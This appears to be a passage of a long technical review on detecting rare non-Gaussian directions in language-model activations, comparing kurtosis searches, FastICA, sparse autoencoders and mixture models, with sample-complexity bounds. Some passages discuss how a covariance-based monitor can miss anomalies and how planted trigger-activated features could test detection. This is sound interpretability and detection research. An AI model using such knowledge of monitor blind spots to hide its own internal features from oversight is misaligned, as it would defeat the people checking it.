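The exhaustive search is infeasible. Excess kurtosis scales with the fourth power of a direction's overlap with $v$, so a trial direction has to be fairly close to $v$ to show a detectable amount. In 4,096 dimensions, fewer than one random direction in $10^{250}$ has an overlap of even 0.5. A practical algorithm has to find $v$ without trying every direction, and this can take more data than recognizing $v$ would.

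Székely and colleagues measure this gap in the spiked cumulant model, where whitening has removed the hidden direction from the covariance. They ask how many samples it takes to tell such data from pure noise with an error rate that goes to zero as $d$ grows. Writing the sample size as $n=d^\theta$, they find three regimes:

- For $\theta<1$ the task is impossible, whatever the computing power. Székely and colleagues prove this with an exact formula for the norm of the likelihood ratio, which measures how far apart the two distributions are.
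- For $1<\theta<2$ the data appear to contain enough information, but no known efficient method can extract it. In small dimensions, a test that tried every candidate direction began to succeed near $\theta=1$, as the formula predicts.
- For $\theta>2$ a fourth-degree polynomial of the data, compared with a threshold, is sufficient.

The $d^2$ boundary has been proved only for tests that use low-degree polynomials. Extending it to all polynomial-time algorithms depends on the low-degree conjecture, which has held up on many benchmark problems but remains unproved. Whitening makes the problem harder because it removes the signal from second-degree polynomials. Without it, a number of samples proportional to $d$ would be enough.

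The amount of data needed depends on the excess kurtosis $k$ as well as the dimension $d$. In the theorem, the signal available to polynomial tests grows with $k^2n/d^2$, which suggests that the search needs about $d^2/k^2$ activations. For the running example, this is again around 17 million. At $p=1/100{,}000$, where $k\approx0.1$, it is about 1.7 billion, ten times the estimate for an exhaustive search.

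This scaling also changes the comparison with PCA. With $k\approx a^4p$, the ratio of the two data requirements becomes $d/a^4$, which does not depend on the firing rate. An efficient fourth-order method would then have the advantage when $a$ exceeds $d^{1/4}$, which is 8 in 4,096 dimensions. The rule $p<1/d$ therefore applies to exhaustive searches with sample kurtosis and may not hold for efficient algorithms. Both estimates favor kurtosis in the running example.

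Székely and colleagues also trained two-layer neural networks to separate the two kinds of data, and compared them with random-feature models, in which the first layer keeps its random initial weights and only the last layer learns. Both performed at chance when the number of samples was proportional to $d$. When it was proportional to $d^2$, only the neural networks learned the task, by turning some of their first-layer weights towards the hidden direction. When the signal was in the covariance, the neural networks needed on the order of $d$ samples and the random-feature models needed on the order of $d^2$. The networks were trained with labels marking which samples were pure noise, so the experiment shows that a network can learn higher-order structure at the predicted sample size, but not that it would find this structure in unlabeled activations.

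### FastICA from a random start

FastICA needs far more data than the best efficient methods. Ricci and colleagues prove that, on the spiked cumulant model, on the order of $d^4$ samples are enough for its first update from a random start to recover the hidden direction. With fewer than about $d^3$ samples, the updated direction is no better than the random starting one.

A rough calculation with the kurtosis contrast gives the same exponents. A random start has an overlap of about $1/\sqrt d$ with $v$. The update cubes it, so the signal along $v$ has size $d^{-3/2}$ for a fixed excess kurtosis. Sampling error adds about $1/\sqrt n$ to each of the $d$ coordinates, giving a noise vector of length $\sqrt{d/n}$. The new overlap is then about

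$$\frac{d^{-3/2}}{\sqrt{d/n}}=\frac{\sqrt n}{d^2}.$$

This approaches 1 only when $n$ is near $d^4$, and it exceeds the initial $1/\sqrt d$ only when $n$ is above $d^3$.

| Samples | Value at $d=4{,}096$ | Who or what needs them |
|---|---|---|
| $d^2$ | 17 million | Best known efficient methods |
| $d^3$ | 69 billion | Plain stochastic gradient descent |
| $d^4$ | 280 trillion | FastICA from a random start |

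These values ignore constants and the strength of the feature, so they are useful for comparing the methods but are not exact requirements. In experiments with $d^2$ samples, the overlap stayed near $1/\sqrt d$. With $d^{3.2}$ samples it rose slowly and erratically, and with $d^4$ FastICA found the direction within a few steps. Reducing the dimension first lowers the requirement, but $d^4$ is still 100 million for $d=100$.

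Hyvärinen and Oja introduced the second term of the update to speed up convergence, but it is essential. Ricci and colleagues prove that with unlimited data a single full update finds the direction almost exactly, whereas an update without the second term leaves the squared overlap at order $1/d$.

The search needs much less data if FastICA starts from a direction already correlated with $v$. Ricci and colleagues cite a method by Auddy and Yuan that finds such a direction with about $d^2$ samples. Standard software does not start this way.

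### Gradient descent and real images

Stochastic gradient descent, the method that trains most neural networks, can also search for a non-Gaussian direction by updating $w$ a little after each new sample. Ricci and colleagues show that the plain version of this method succeeds with slightly more than $d^3$ samples and fails with fewer. Near a random start, the average of the contrast function is almost flat, so the updates carry little information about which way to go.

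Smoothing can reduce the data requirement to about $d^2$ by averaging the contrast over directions some distance from $w$, where the function is less flat, instead of evaluating it at $w$ alone. This works for kurtosis because the first informative term in its expansion has order four, the same as that of the data. It does not work for log-cosh, whose expansion begins at order two, so the requirement stays near $d^3$. Log-cosh is therefore a worse choice for this method, even though it resists isolated outliers better.

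FastICA needed less data on real images than the theory predicts. On small patches of ImageNet photographs, it made no progress with $2d$ samples, but with $2d^2$ it began finding a non-Gaussian direction from the first steps. Ricci and colleagues ruled out skewness as the reason, because the usual contrast functions are even and ignore odd-order cumulants. They confirmed this with artificial data that had a third cumulant but no fourth, on which FastICA found nothing.

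They next tried artificial data in which the hidden variable had a Laplace distribution, whose tails resemble those of image features. The number of samples needed still followed the theorem, although random fluctuations were larger and may sometimes help a search get started. The most likely explanation is that images are very strongly non-Gaussian. The fourth moment along directions that FastICA found was more than twice its value along random directions, compared with exactly twice for a Laplace variable. The estimated ratio was still changing with patch size, so its exact value is uncertain.

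### Help from a correlated signal in the covariance

Neural networks learn higher-order structure in images quickly, which is hard to reconcile with a requirement of $d^3$ samples. Bardone and Goldt (2024) offer an explanation in *Sliding Down the Stairs*. Their data model has two perpendicular hidden directions, $u$ and $v$. A Gaussian variable $\lambda$ adds variance along $u$ that PCA could detect, while a variable $\nu$ equal to $\pm1$ adds only higher-order structure along $v$. They analyze how a single neuron trained by stochastic gradient descent learns to tell such data from pure noise.

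If $\lambda$ and $\nu$ are independent, the neuron learns $u$ with about $d\log^2d$ samples but needs about $d^3$ to learn $v$, the same as if $u were absent. If they are positively correlated, about $d\log^2d$ samples are enough for both. In 4,096 dimensions, again ignoring constants, learning $v$ takes about 280,000 samples with the correlation and 69 billion without it. A weak correlation is enough if it does not shrink as the dimension grows.

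The mechanism appears in the terms of the loss that matter early in training. If $\alpha_u$ and $\alpha_v$ are the neuron's overlaps with the two directions, the force pulling it towards $v$ is approximately

$$c_{11}\alpha_u+4c_{04}\alpha_v^3,$$

where $c_{11}$ is zero for independent variables and positive for correlated ones. At the start both overlaps are tiny, so the cubed term is negligible. With correlation, progress along $u$ pulls the neuron towards $v$ as well. The proof requires the two initial overlaps to have the same sign, which happens in half of all random starts. Wide networks in the experiments did not have this difficulty, presumably because some neurons always start with matching signs.

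Correlation also puts part of the signal into the covariance. Bardone and Goldt calculate that it adds a term linking $u$ and $v$, so the first principal component is partly aligned with $v$. To check whether the network used more than the mean and covariance, they also tested it on Gaussian data that matched both. Its performance on the two kinds of data began to differ after about 10,000 training steps, compared with more than a million when the variables were independent. The network was therefore using higher-order structure, and the covariance had helped it find that structure sooner.

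A similar hint could exist for a rare feature if its firing were correlated with a high-variance property of the text, such as topic. Whitening the activations first would erase this hint, so ICA would not benefit in the same way. The speedup also applies only to features partly visible in the covariance.

### Directions that match more Gaussian moments

The $d^2$ sample requirement applies when kurtosis is the first statistic to differ from its Gaussian value. If the first difference appears at a higher order, efficient methods need more samples. Theorists study this in non-Gaussian component analysis with a single hidden direction, along which the first $k-1$ moments match those of a standard Gaussian and the $k$-th does not.

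*Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (2024) proves a lower bound on the number of samples needed by the sum-of-squares hierarchy, a powerful family of algorithms that replace a polynomial problem with a sequence of convex ones. Under mild further conditions, with fewer than about $d^{k/2}$ samples, these algorithms cannot rule out a hidden direction even when the data are pure Gaussian noise. The theorem covers versions of the hierarchy whose degree, which determines their running time, grows slowly with the dimension.

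Earlier lower bounds concern statistical query algorithms, which can use averages of bounded functions of the data but not the individual samples (*Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction*, 2021). The original results required matching moments and a finite chi-squared norm. The second condition excludes distributions that put positive probability on single values. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues later proved near-optimal bounds from matching moments alone (*SQ Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis with Weaker Assumptions*, 2024).

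After whitening, a feature that fires on a third of inputs, with positive and negative values equally often, first differs from a Gaussian at order six. The bound is then about $d^3$ samples, or 69 billion in 4,096 dimensions. A search using kurtosis, a fourth-order statistic, would fail with any amount of data. A rare one-sided feature first differs at order three, which lowers the bound to about $d^{3/2}$, although the feature's small skewness makes the actual requirement larger.

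More generally, structure built to match many Gaussian moments can defeat efficient tests even when it is far from Gaussian.

### From idealized models to real activations

The theorems on spiked cumulant models and non-Gaussian component analysis assume that the data are exactly Gaussian in every direction except a few hidden ones. A trained network's activations could be non-Gaussian in many directions, and a search would then have to distinguish a rare feature from other real structure as well as from chance. Székely and colleagues describe backgrounds other than white Gaussian noise as a key challenge for the theory. Many features could also make the search easier, because a random starting point is likely to be closer to the nearest of a thousand directions than to one chosen in advance. This helps only if the investigator will accept whichever feature the search finds first.

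The theorems also assume that the distribution along $v$ stays fixed as the dimension $d$ grows, so they do not cover a feature whose firing rate falls as $1/d$ or faster. It is not clear from the bounds how the constants depend on rarity. Ricci and colleagues assume that the hidden variable's tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's, although their Laplace experiments suggest that this is stricter than necessary.

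Assuming random starts is another simplification, because a search can start from a stored activation instead. If the feature fires in that activation, the initial overlap with $v$ is about $10/\sqrt{4{,}196}\approx0.15$, ten times that of a random direction. On average, one activation in 10,000 would provide such a start, so the search would need many attempts. It would also have to leave the starting activation out of its averages to avoid the spurious kurtosis that activation would create in its own direction. The theorems on FastICA and gradient descent do not cover this strategy.

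The theory assumes independent samples, but tokens from one document share a subject, a style and often the same sentences of context. A million activations from a few thousand documents therefore contain less information than a million that each come from a different document. This affects rare features most. If a feature's 1,700 firings all come from 20 documents about the same subject, a search may return a direction that mixes the feature with everything else those documents have in common.

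## What ICA finds in language model activations

Researchers first applied ICA to the word embeddings of language models, the fixed vectors that represent words regardless of context. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites two studies in which ICA recovered interpretable components from such embeddings (Yamagiwa et al., 2023; Musil and Mareček, 2024). An embedding table has one row per word, so rare and common words have equal weight, whereas in activations collected from running text, a rare feature appears only as often as the text triggers it.

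### ICA as a baseline for sparse autoencoders

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, compared ICA with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that reconstruct each activation from a few directions in a learned dictionary. They mainly studied two small language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, and scored 150 directions from each method for interpretability. For each direction, GPT-4 described what the text fragments with the highest activity had in common. GPT-3.5 then used this description to predict the direction's activity on ten other fragments, five on which it was highly active and five chosen at random. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

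The SAE directions scored highest overall, with the largest lead in the early layers. ICA came second, ahead of PCA, random directions and the network's own coordinates. It roughly matched the SAEs in layer 4, and the SAEs had almost no advantage in the final layer. ICA components are normally non-zero on nearly all inputs, while SAE entries are active on only some. When Cunningham and colleagues limited ICA to the same number of active directions per input as the SAEs, the gap hardly narrowed.

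ICA was run on only about 4 million activations because it converged slowly. The small sample probably doesn't explain ICA's lower scores, at least in Pythia-70M, whose activations have 512 dimensions. With $n$ samples in $d$ dimensions, a search can find excess kurtosis of about $d^2/n$ in pure noise, which here is only 0.07. The comparison also gives little evidence about rare features, because the scoring procedure skipped any direction that was active in fewer than 20 of 50,000 text fragments.

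Cunningham and colleagues also found that features with higher kurtosis tended to be more interpretable across their learned dictionaries. The correlation was weak, reported as 0.24 in one place and 0.15 in another, but the correlation with variance was only 0.02. They attribute this to interference from the many other features active along any given direction, which is roughly Gaussian by the central limit theorem, so a real feature would stand out by its heavy tails.

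### Making FastICA converge

Liu and Han argue that this comparison underestimated ICA because it used a standard implementation of FastICA, which often fails to converge on language model activations. They fitted ICA to GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, whose activations have 768, 2,304 and 2,048 dimensions. For each layer they collected one million activations from random positions in Pile-10k, a sample of 10,000 documents. They used the log-cosh contrast, updated all directions together, and changed the usual procedure in three ways:

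1. They divide every activation by its length before centering and whitening. A few tokens have activations far longer than the rest, and this step limits their influence.
2. FastICA normally accepts a fit only when every direction has stopped changing. If a layer fails this test, they accept it once 95% of its directions have stopped, and mark the others as unstable.
3. If a layer still fails, they halve the number of components and fit again, down to a minimum of 16.

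They measured the effect of the first two changes on the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small. The table gives the number of layers accepted.

| Activations | Neither change | Normalized | 95% rule | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 100,000 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 10 |

With a million activations, the two changes together raised the number of accepted layers from 2 to 10 and reduced total iterations by 21.5%.

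Convergence doesn't prove that the directions are real. With normalization, ICA converged for nine layers given only 1,000 activations in 768 dimensions. With so few samples, the noise floor $d^2/n$ is about 590, so the direction of almost any single activation looks extremely non-Gaussian.

Refitting with fewer components could also lose rare features, because FastICA normally does this by keeping only the widest principal components.

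### Kurtosis compared with the noise floor

Liu and Han compared the excess kurtosis of ICA directions, directions from public SAE dictionaries, and 32,768 random directions per layer. In all three models, random directions were close to Gaussian, SAE directions had heavier tails, and ICA directions had the heaviest. Variation in activation length would have given the random directions heavy tails too, so it can't explain the heavy tails in the ICA and SAE directions.

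ICA's lead over the SAEs is weaker evidence, because ICA was optimized to find non-Gaussian directions, while the SAEs were trained only to reconstruct activations. The comparison also used different kinds of vectors. For ICA, Liu and Han used the vectors that measure a component's strength, which cancel out the other components. For the SAEs, they used the directions that the dictionary adds together to reconstruct an activation, and projections onto these pick up interference from other features.

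A better check on ICA is whether its kurtosis values exceed those a search could find in noise. Liu and Han list the excess kurtosis of 150 randomly chosen components, 145 from activations and five from embedding tables. The next table compares the 145 activation values with $d^2/n$ for a million activations.

| Model | Noise floor $d^2/n$ | Components | Median excess kurtosis | Above the floor |
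|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.59 | 50 | 23.5 | 49 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.3 | 47 | 17 | 41 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 4.2 | 48 | 20.5 | 42 |

Most of the components are far above the floor, and those below it tend to be hard to interpret. Human annotators gave a low-confidence label or no label to nine of the 13 components below the floor, compared with only five of the 132 above it.

The floor may be too high for Gemma. Its 47 components are all numbered 890 or lower, which suggests that Liu and Han fitted most layers with at most 1,152 components, half the full number. If so, the floor would be 1.3, and 44 of the 47 would exceed it. For all three models, the floor is only a rough guide because it assumes a search by kurtosis, and log-cosh is less sensitive to single activations.

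A more serious weakness is that Liu and Han measured kurtosis on the same corpus they used for fitting, and they describe no held-out split. A component fitted to a handful of unusual activations would have high kurtosis on this corpus and much lower kurtosis on new text. High kurtosis also doesn't guarantee that a component represents something general. One Qwen component has an excess kurtosis of 184, but the annotators' best guess, with low confidence, was that it responds to a memorized string in a code snippet.

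### What the components respond to

For the human audit, Liu and Han drew 50 converged components at random from each model. An annotator studied the text that activated a component most strongly, proposed a label, and then wrote new prompts that should or should not activate the component. Of the 150 components, 142 received a label, 127 of them with high confidence.

The largest group, with 54 components, responded to particular words, and another 33 responded to short phrases. Others tracked letters, sentence structure, topics or repetition. One component in GPT-2 Small responded to the word "after". It scored −22.4 on a new sentence containing the word and −1.0 on the same sentence with "when" in its place. The sign of an ICA component is arbitrary, so the large negative score indicates a strong response. Another component scored 21.5 on a sentence of video-game advice and 0.2 on a sentence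 about a dinner with the same structure.

These prompts partly make up for the missing held-out test, because a component fitted to a few stored activations would probably not respond correctly to new sentences. A second annotator wrote new prompts for all 127 high-confidence labels and judged 121 of the labels supported, six partly supported and none wrong.

But the second annotator saw the original labels, which may have made agreement more likely. Liu and Han describe the annotators only as experts and do not say whether they were independent of the project. They also did not audit random directions or SAE features in the same way, so the 142 labels have no baseline.

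The components can also be read together to describe one activation. Liu and Han gave GPT-2 Small a paragraph that used "bank" four times, twice for a financial institution and twice for a riverside. The embedding of "bank" was the same each time, but in later layers the first financial use activated components for money and organizations, while the first riverside use activated components for water, places and sitting. The last use referred to a riverside but still activated financial components, because the model had not yet processed the later words that made its meaning clear.

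### High kurtosis and short contexts

Some components depend on a single word and others on a longer passage. To measure this, Liu and Han took about 20 of each component's strongest examples and gave the model only the last token of each, then the last two, and so on up to 11. They recorded how many tokens it took for the component to be among the 15 strongest again, with the same sign. The average of these counts is the component's effective receptive field.

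Components with higher kurtosis generally needed less context, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models. The component for "after" had an excess kurtosis of 298 and needed only one token. A component for gaming language (excess kurtosis 31) needed 3.2 tokens on average, and one for repeated section headers (23) needed 7.7.

This may help explain why Cunningham and colleagues found a link between kurtosis and interpretability. A few examples are enough to reveal the pattern when a component responds to one word, but when it depends on a longer passage, the cause may lie outside the text shown to the annotator or language model.

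The correlation is a problem when ranking components by kurtosis to find rare features, because the top of the list would mostly be components that track individual words and short phrases. A component that tracked something broader, such as the purpose of a conversation, would probably rank lower.

### Probing and perturbation tests

Liu and Han also tested ICA on SAEBench, a standard set of benchmarks for SAEs. The first benchmark, sparse probing, checks whether a few features are enough to recognize a category, such as world news. It ranks features by how much their average activity differs between texts inside and outside the category, trains a simple classifier on the top $k$, and measures its accuracy on new texts.

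On average across eight datasets and two layers per model, ICA performed about as well as the public SAEs. It consistently beat PCA and inference-time decomposition of activations (ITDA), a dictionary method that needs little training. The comparison with PCA is the most informative because PCA uses the same activations and also returns at most $d$ directions, but chooses them by variance. ICA's lead over PCA is therefore evidence that non-Gaussianity is a better guide to useful directions than variance.

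The second benchmark, targeted probe perturbation, checks whether removing a few features affects one category without disturbing others. It sets the $N$ features most associated with a category to zero and measures how much this degrades a classifier for that category compared with classifiers for other categories. ICA did better than the public SAEs when $N$ was small or moderate, but the SAEs matched or outperformed it when $N$ was large. On the project page for *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han attribute this to ICA's limited number of components. By $N=500$, the test has removed a large share of them, which degrades the classifiers for other categories too.

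In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) recommends against using targeted probe perturbation to evaluate SAEs. When Chanin ran the test five times on the same SAE with $N=50$, the average score was 0.094 with a standard deviation of 0.021. Two single runs would have to differ by about 0.083 for the difference to be statistically reliable. At $N=500$, scores worsened as an SAE received more training. Liu and Han acknowledge this criticism and do not rely on the test alone. Averaging over layers and datasets should reduce the noise, but ICA's advantage appears mostly at smaller values of $N$, where Chanin found the test least stable.

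Chanin found sparse probing more reliable, especially a version with 113 datasets, though even that version could barely distinguish variants of the same SAE design. Neither benchmark measures how well ICA represents rare features, because both need enough examples of each category to train a classifier and therefore use common categories such as news topics and professions.

### Overlap with SAE directions

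To see whether ICA and SAEs find the same structure, Liu and Han matched each ICA component to the SAE direction with the largest absolute cosine, which is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for perpendicular ones. Most components had a moderate match. In GPT-2 Small, the best match had an absolute cosine of 0.44 for the "after" component, 0.75 for a component for repeated patterns, and 0.10 for a "water" component.

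The best match among 30,000 random directions in 768 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.15. The SAE therefore has at least a partial counterpart to the "after" component but no real counterpart to the "water" component.

Liu and Han then looked at nine components chosen for low, middling or high overlap. They checked whether the matching SAE feature was also active on the text where each component was strongest. It was inactive for the three low-overlap components and active for the other six. So ICA and SAEs find some of the same features, but the unmatched ICA components are not necessarily better. A weak match could mean that the SAE missed a feature or split it among several entries, or that ICA combined several features into one direction.

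### How rare the ICA components are

The published scores allow a rough estimate of how often a component fires. If scores have variance 1, as FastICA usually scales them, and a component fires at strength $A$ on a small fraction $p$ of tokens, its excess kurtosis is about $A^4p$. The "after" component scored about 22.6 in magnitude on new prompts and has an excess kurtosis of 298, which gives

$$p\approx\frac{298}{22.6^4}\approx0.0011,$$

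or one token in 900. The gaming component scored 16.4 and 21.5 on two prompts, which puts strong firings between one token in 2,300 and one in 7,000. These estimates assume that the prompts produced typical scores, and they ignore weaker activity.

The feature in the running example, which fires on one activation in 10,000 with strength 10, has an excess kurtosis of only 0.98. All but seven of the 150 audited components exceed this. ICA returns at most $d$ components, so it could easily miss a feature like this one in favor of more strongly non-Gaussian features.

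Sample size also limits what ICA can find. With a million activations, a feature of strength 10 would have to fire on at least about one token in 17,000 to reach the noise floor in GPT-2 Small, and one in 1,700 in Gemma 2 2B at full dimension. A stronger feature could be much rarer and still reach it.

### Larger dictionaries

SAEs are not limited to $d$ directions. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a layer of 512 neurons with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, trained on 8 billion activations. Their SAE computes the strengths $f$ of the features and a reconstruction $\hat x$ as

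$$f=\operatorname{ReLU}\big(W_e(x-b_d)+b_e\big),\qquad \hat x=b_d+W_d f .$$

The ReLU function replaces negative values with zero, and the columns of $W_d$ are the feature directions. Training adjusts the matrices $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the offsets $b_e$ and $b_d$ to minimize the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength of the active features:

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\alpha\sum_i f_i .$$

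This method relies on non-Gaussian structure, even though its formula contains no kurtosis. In white Gaussian data all directions are equivalent, so the penalty favors none of them. If a rare feature is present, using its direction allows a sparser description of the data than using a random one. Cunningham and colleagues cite Qu and colleagues (2019), who showed that finding a sparse dictionary can be rewritten as finding directions along which the data's projections have large fourth powers, which is close to maximizing kurtosis.

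However, SAEs and kurtosis can rank features differently. If an SAE has no entry for a feature of strength $a$ and firing rate $p$, each firing adds about $a^2$ to the squared error, or $a^2p$ per activation on average. The feature adds the same amount to the variance, but about $a^4p$ to the fourth cumulant.

| Feature | Error saved, $a^2p$ | Fourth cumulant, $a^4p$ |
|---|---|---|
| Strength 10, one activation in 10,000 | 0.010 | 1.0 |
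| Strength 5, one activation in 1,000 | 0.025 | 0.63 |

If an SAE could represent only one of these features, it would benefit more from the common one, while a kurtosis search would rank the rare one higher. This argument leaves out the sparsity penalty and overlap between features, but it suggests why an SAE might need a very large dictionary to include rare features.

Large dictionaries need much more data than ICA. Liu and Han used a million activations for ICA and report that the public Gemma Scope SAEs trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens each. A feature that fires on one activation in 100,000 would appear about ten times in a million activations and 80,000 times in 8 billion.

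### Concept frequency and dictionary size

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found that rarer concepts systematically require larger dictionaries. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but their largest dictionary, with 34 million features, covered only about 60% of them. So the absence of a concept from a dictionary does not show that the model lacks it.

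*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) reports that larger SAEs may use their extra room for narrower combinations of concepts that smaller SAEs already contain, as well as for rarer features, because such combinations make the description sparser. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) describes specialized SAEs for rare concepts within a chosen domain, which requires knowing in advance which domain to search.

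A feature's presence in one dictionary is not conclusive either, because two SAEs trained on the same data can learn different concepts, according to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). In experiments described in *Position* (2025), how reliably SAEs relearned a feature depended on its frequency and on the share of the dictionary available for related features. The link between frequency and reproducibility was stronger in larger dictionaries.

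Large dictionaries can also appear to contain a concept by chance. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) measured how well SAE features for image models matched concepts that people had labeled. Scores for an untrained SAE rose steadily as its dictionary grew from 128 to 4,096 entries, because more entries give more chances for an accidental match. For example, none of the four images retrieved for one rare concept, birds with purple underparts, showed the color.

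### Mixtures of local Gaussians

A mixture model can also represent structure that a single mean and covariance would miss. It divides the activations into regions and gives each its own mean and covariance. The mixture as a whole is usually not Gaussian, even though each region is.

To avoid estimating a full covariance for every region, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, use a mixture of factor analyzers, which describes an activation in region $k$ as

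$$x=\mu_k+W_kz+\epsilon .$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the center of the region, $W_k$ holds ten directions of variation, $z$ is a vector of ten independent standard Gaussians, and $\epsilon$ is noise that is independent across coordinates. The region's covariance is $W_kW_k^{\mathsf T}+\Psi$, where $\Psi$ is a diagonal matrix of noise variances that all regions share. For Llama-3.1-8B, with 4,096 dimensions, each region needs about 45,000 numbers, compared with 8.4 million for a full covariance.

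Models with 1,000 to 32,000 regions were fitted to 100 million activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Some regions were narrow, such as one centered on the word "National", and others covered broad themes such as movies. The share of narrow regions grew with the number of regions in Gemma, but most regions in Llama remained broad even with 32,000. Moving activations towards the center of a region usually steered the model's output better than using SAE features.

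Each of the 32,000 regions holds an average of about 3,100 of the 100 million activations, so a region could in principle represent a rare feature. But this works best if the activations containing the feature form their own cluster, because a feature that can appear in any context shifts activations in many different regions.

The fitting procedure could also overlook a small cluster. It starts with $k$-means, which groups activations by squared distance. In the rare-feature model with 4,096 dimensions, the squared distance between two background activations averages about 8,200, and a feature of strength 10 adds only 100. The initial regions would therefore barely reflect the feature, though later training can move them.

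### Tests with known rare features

In their audit, Liu and Han started with components that ICA had found and tried to determine what they meant. Learning which rare features ICA misses would require starting with features whose firing rates are known and checking whether ICA recovers them. Neither Liu and Han nor Cunningham and colleagues did this, so neither study shows that ICA can find a feature known to be rare.

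The synthetic data that Chanin used to audit SAE benchmarks would be suitable for testing ICA. It contains 16,384 features with known directions and a wide range of firing rates, including some that tend to occur together and some that exclude each other. Chanin tested several kinds of SAE on this data, but not ICA. The SAEs had 4,096 entries, and Chanin assumed they would learn roughly the 4,096 most frequent features.

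Researchers could test ICA on a real language model by planting a rare feature and checking whether ICA finds its direction. In *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained 48 small add-ons to a language model. Each add-on detects a trigger, such as a topic or a three-digit code, and then adds a known direction to the activations. The add-ons for codes responded to 95.3% of new prompts with the right code and 0.1% of prompts with unrelated codes. With such an add-on, researchers could set the feature's firing rate by controlling how often the trigger appears in the text.

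De Schamphelaere and colleagues built the add-ons to test a different step, interpreting a direction that has already been found. The usual method is to search a corpus for text that strongly activates the direction, but the corpus may contain few examples of a rare feature. The team instead trained a language model to write activating text. Its batches of eight examples activated 89% of SAE features that it had not seen in training. When given the directions that the add-ons use to detect topics, the model named the topic in 69% of its samples, compared with 49% for corpus search. With three-digit codes, it never succeeded, and corpus search succeeded only 5% of the time. Even if ICA recovered the direction of a rare trigger, researchers might be unable to tell what activates it.

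## Heavy tails that do not signal an anomaly

A search for non-Gaussian directions will find some even in a language model that has nothing wrong with it. Ordinary training gives transformer language models a few coordinates with enormous values. Many more heavy-tailed directions come from ordinary language. Over half of the ICA components that Liu and Han audited respond to particular words or short phrases.

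### Massive activations and attention sinks

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the largest coordinate in one middle layer of LLaMA2-7B was 2,622, while the median magnitude was 0.2. The paper calls such values massive activations, where "activation" means a single coordinate rather than the whole vector. In this model they occurred in only two of the 4,096 coordinates, on the first token and on the first period or newline. They hardly depended on the text, and across 100 sequences the largest averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141.

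In the rare-feature model, this is a very strong rare feature. Suppose that only the first token of each 4,096-token text has the massive value, and that the coordinate otherwise has a standard deviation of 0.5. The feature's strength is then about 5,000 and its excess kurtosis about 4,090. It also multiplies the variance by about 6,000, so a covariance-based monitor detects it too. But the inflated variance can hide anomalies. An anomaly ten background standard deviations out along this coordinate is only 0.13 standard deviations out after whitening.

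Massive activations usually accompany attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of a model's attention regardless of their meaning. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trace the connection:

1. The first token can attend only to itself, so an attention block applies the same linear map to it in every text. This turns its activation towards a fixed trigger direction.
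2. An early feed-forward block, which processes each token separately, squares and amplifies the projection onto that direction. This creates values in the thousands in a few coordinates.
3. Each block adds its output to the running activation, so the values persist until a late block adds their opposites.
4. In between, each block rescales its input to a fixed length before using it. The massive coordinates dominate that length, so all such tokens end up as nearly the same vector, which attention heads can use as a default target.

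Which token comes first matters little. In seven Llama and Qwen models, at least 98% of the vocabulary produced massive values when placed first. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces the abrupt start of these values to one layer, after which the direction stays stable. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) narrow down what triggers them to one coordinate of a feed-forward block's input, whose position is fixed for each model.

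### Outlier dimensions and a different kurtosis

Some coordinates are large on most tokens rather than on a few. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, found such outlier dimensions in all four large models they examined, including GPT-OSS and Qwen3-Next, which have no prominent massive activations. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) links outlier dimensions to the uneven frequency of tokens in the training data.

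An outlier dimension need not have heavy tails. If a coordinate equals 20 plus standard Gaussian noise on every token, its excess kurtosis across tokens is zero, and only its mean is unusual.

In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) detected these dimensions with a different kurtosis, computed across the coordinates of each token's activation and then averaged over tokens. They wanted to test whether the coordinate axes are special. The transformer's mathematics gives no reason to expect this, because one can rotate the running activation, rotate the weight matrices to match, and get the same function. If features point in random directions, the $d$ coordinates of one token's activation should look like draws from a Gaussian. In a model with 200 million parameters, the average kurtosis was far above the Gaussian value, but it returned almost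 exactly to that value when the same activations were randomly rotated.

Kurtosis across coordinates and kurtosis across tokens can disagree completely. If one of 1,280 coordinates, the number in that model, equals 20 plus Gaussian noise and the others are standard Gaussian, excess kurtosis is about 72 across coordinates but zero across tokens in every direction. Conversely, a rare feature of strength 10 along a random direction in 4,096 dimensions shifts each coordinate by only about 0.16 when it is active, so kurtosis across coordinates barely changes.

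He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, use a third version of kurtosis. They first compute the root-mean-square size of each coordinate across tokens, then the kurtosis of those $d$ sizes. The mean and covariance of the cloud determine this number entirely, so it contains no higher-order information about the cloud, even though it is called a kurtosis.

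### How training creates and removes outliers

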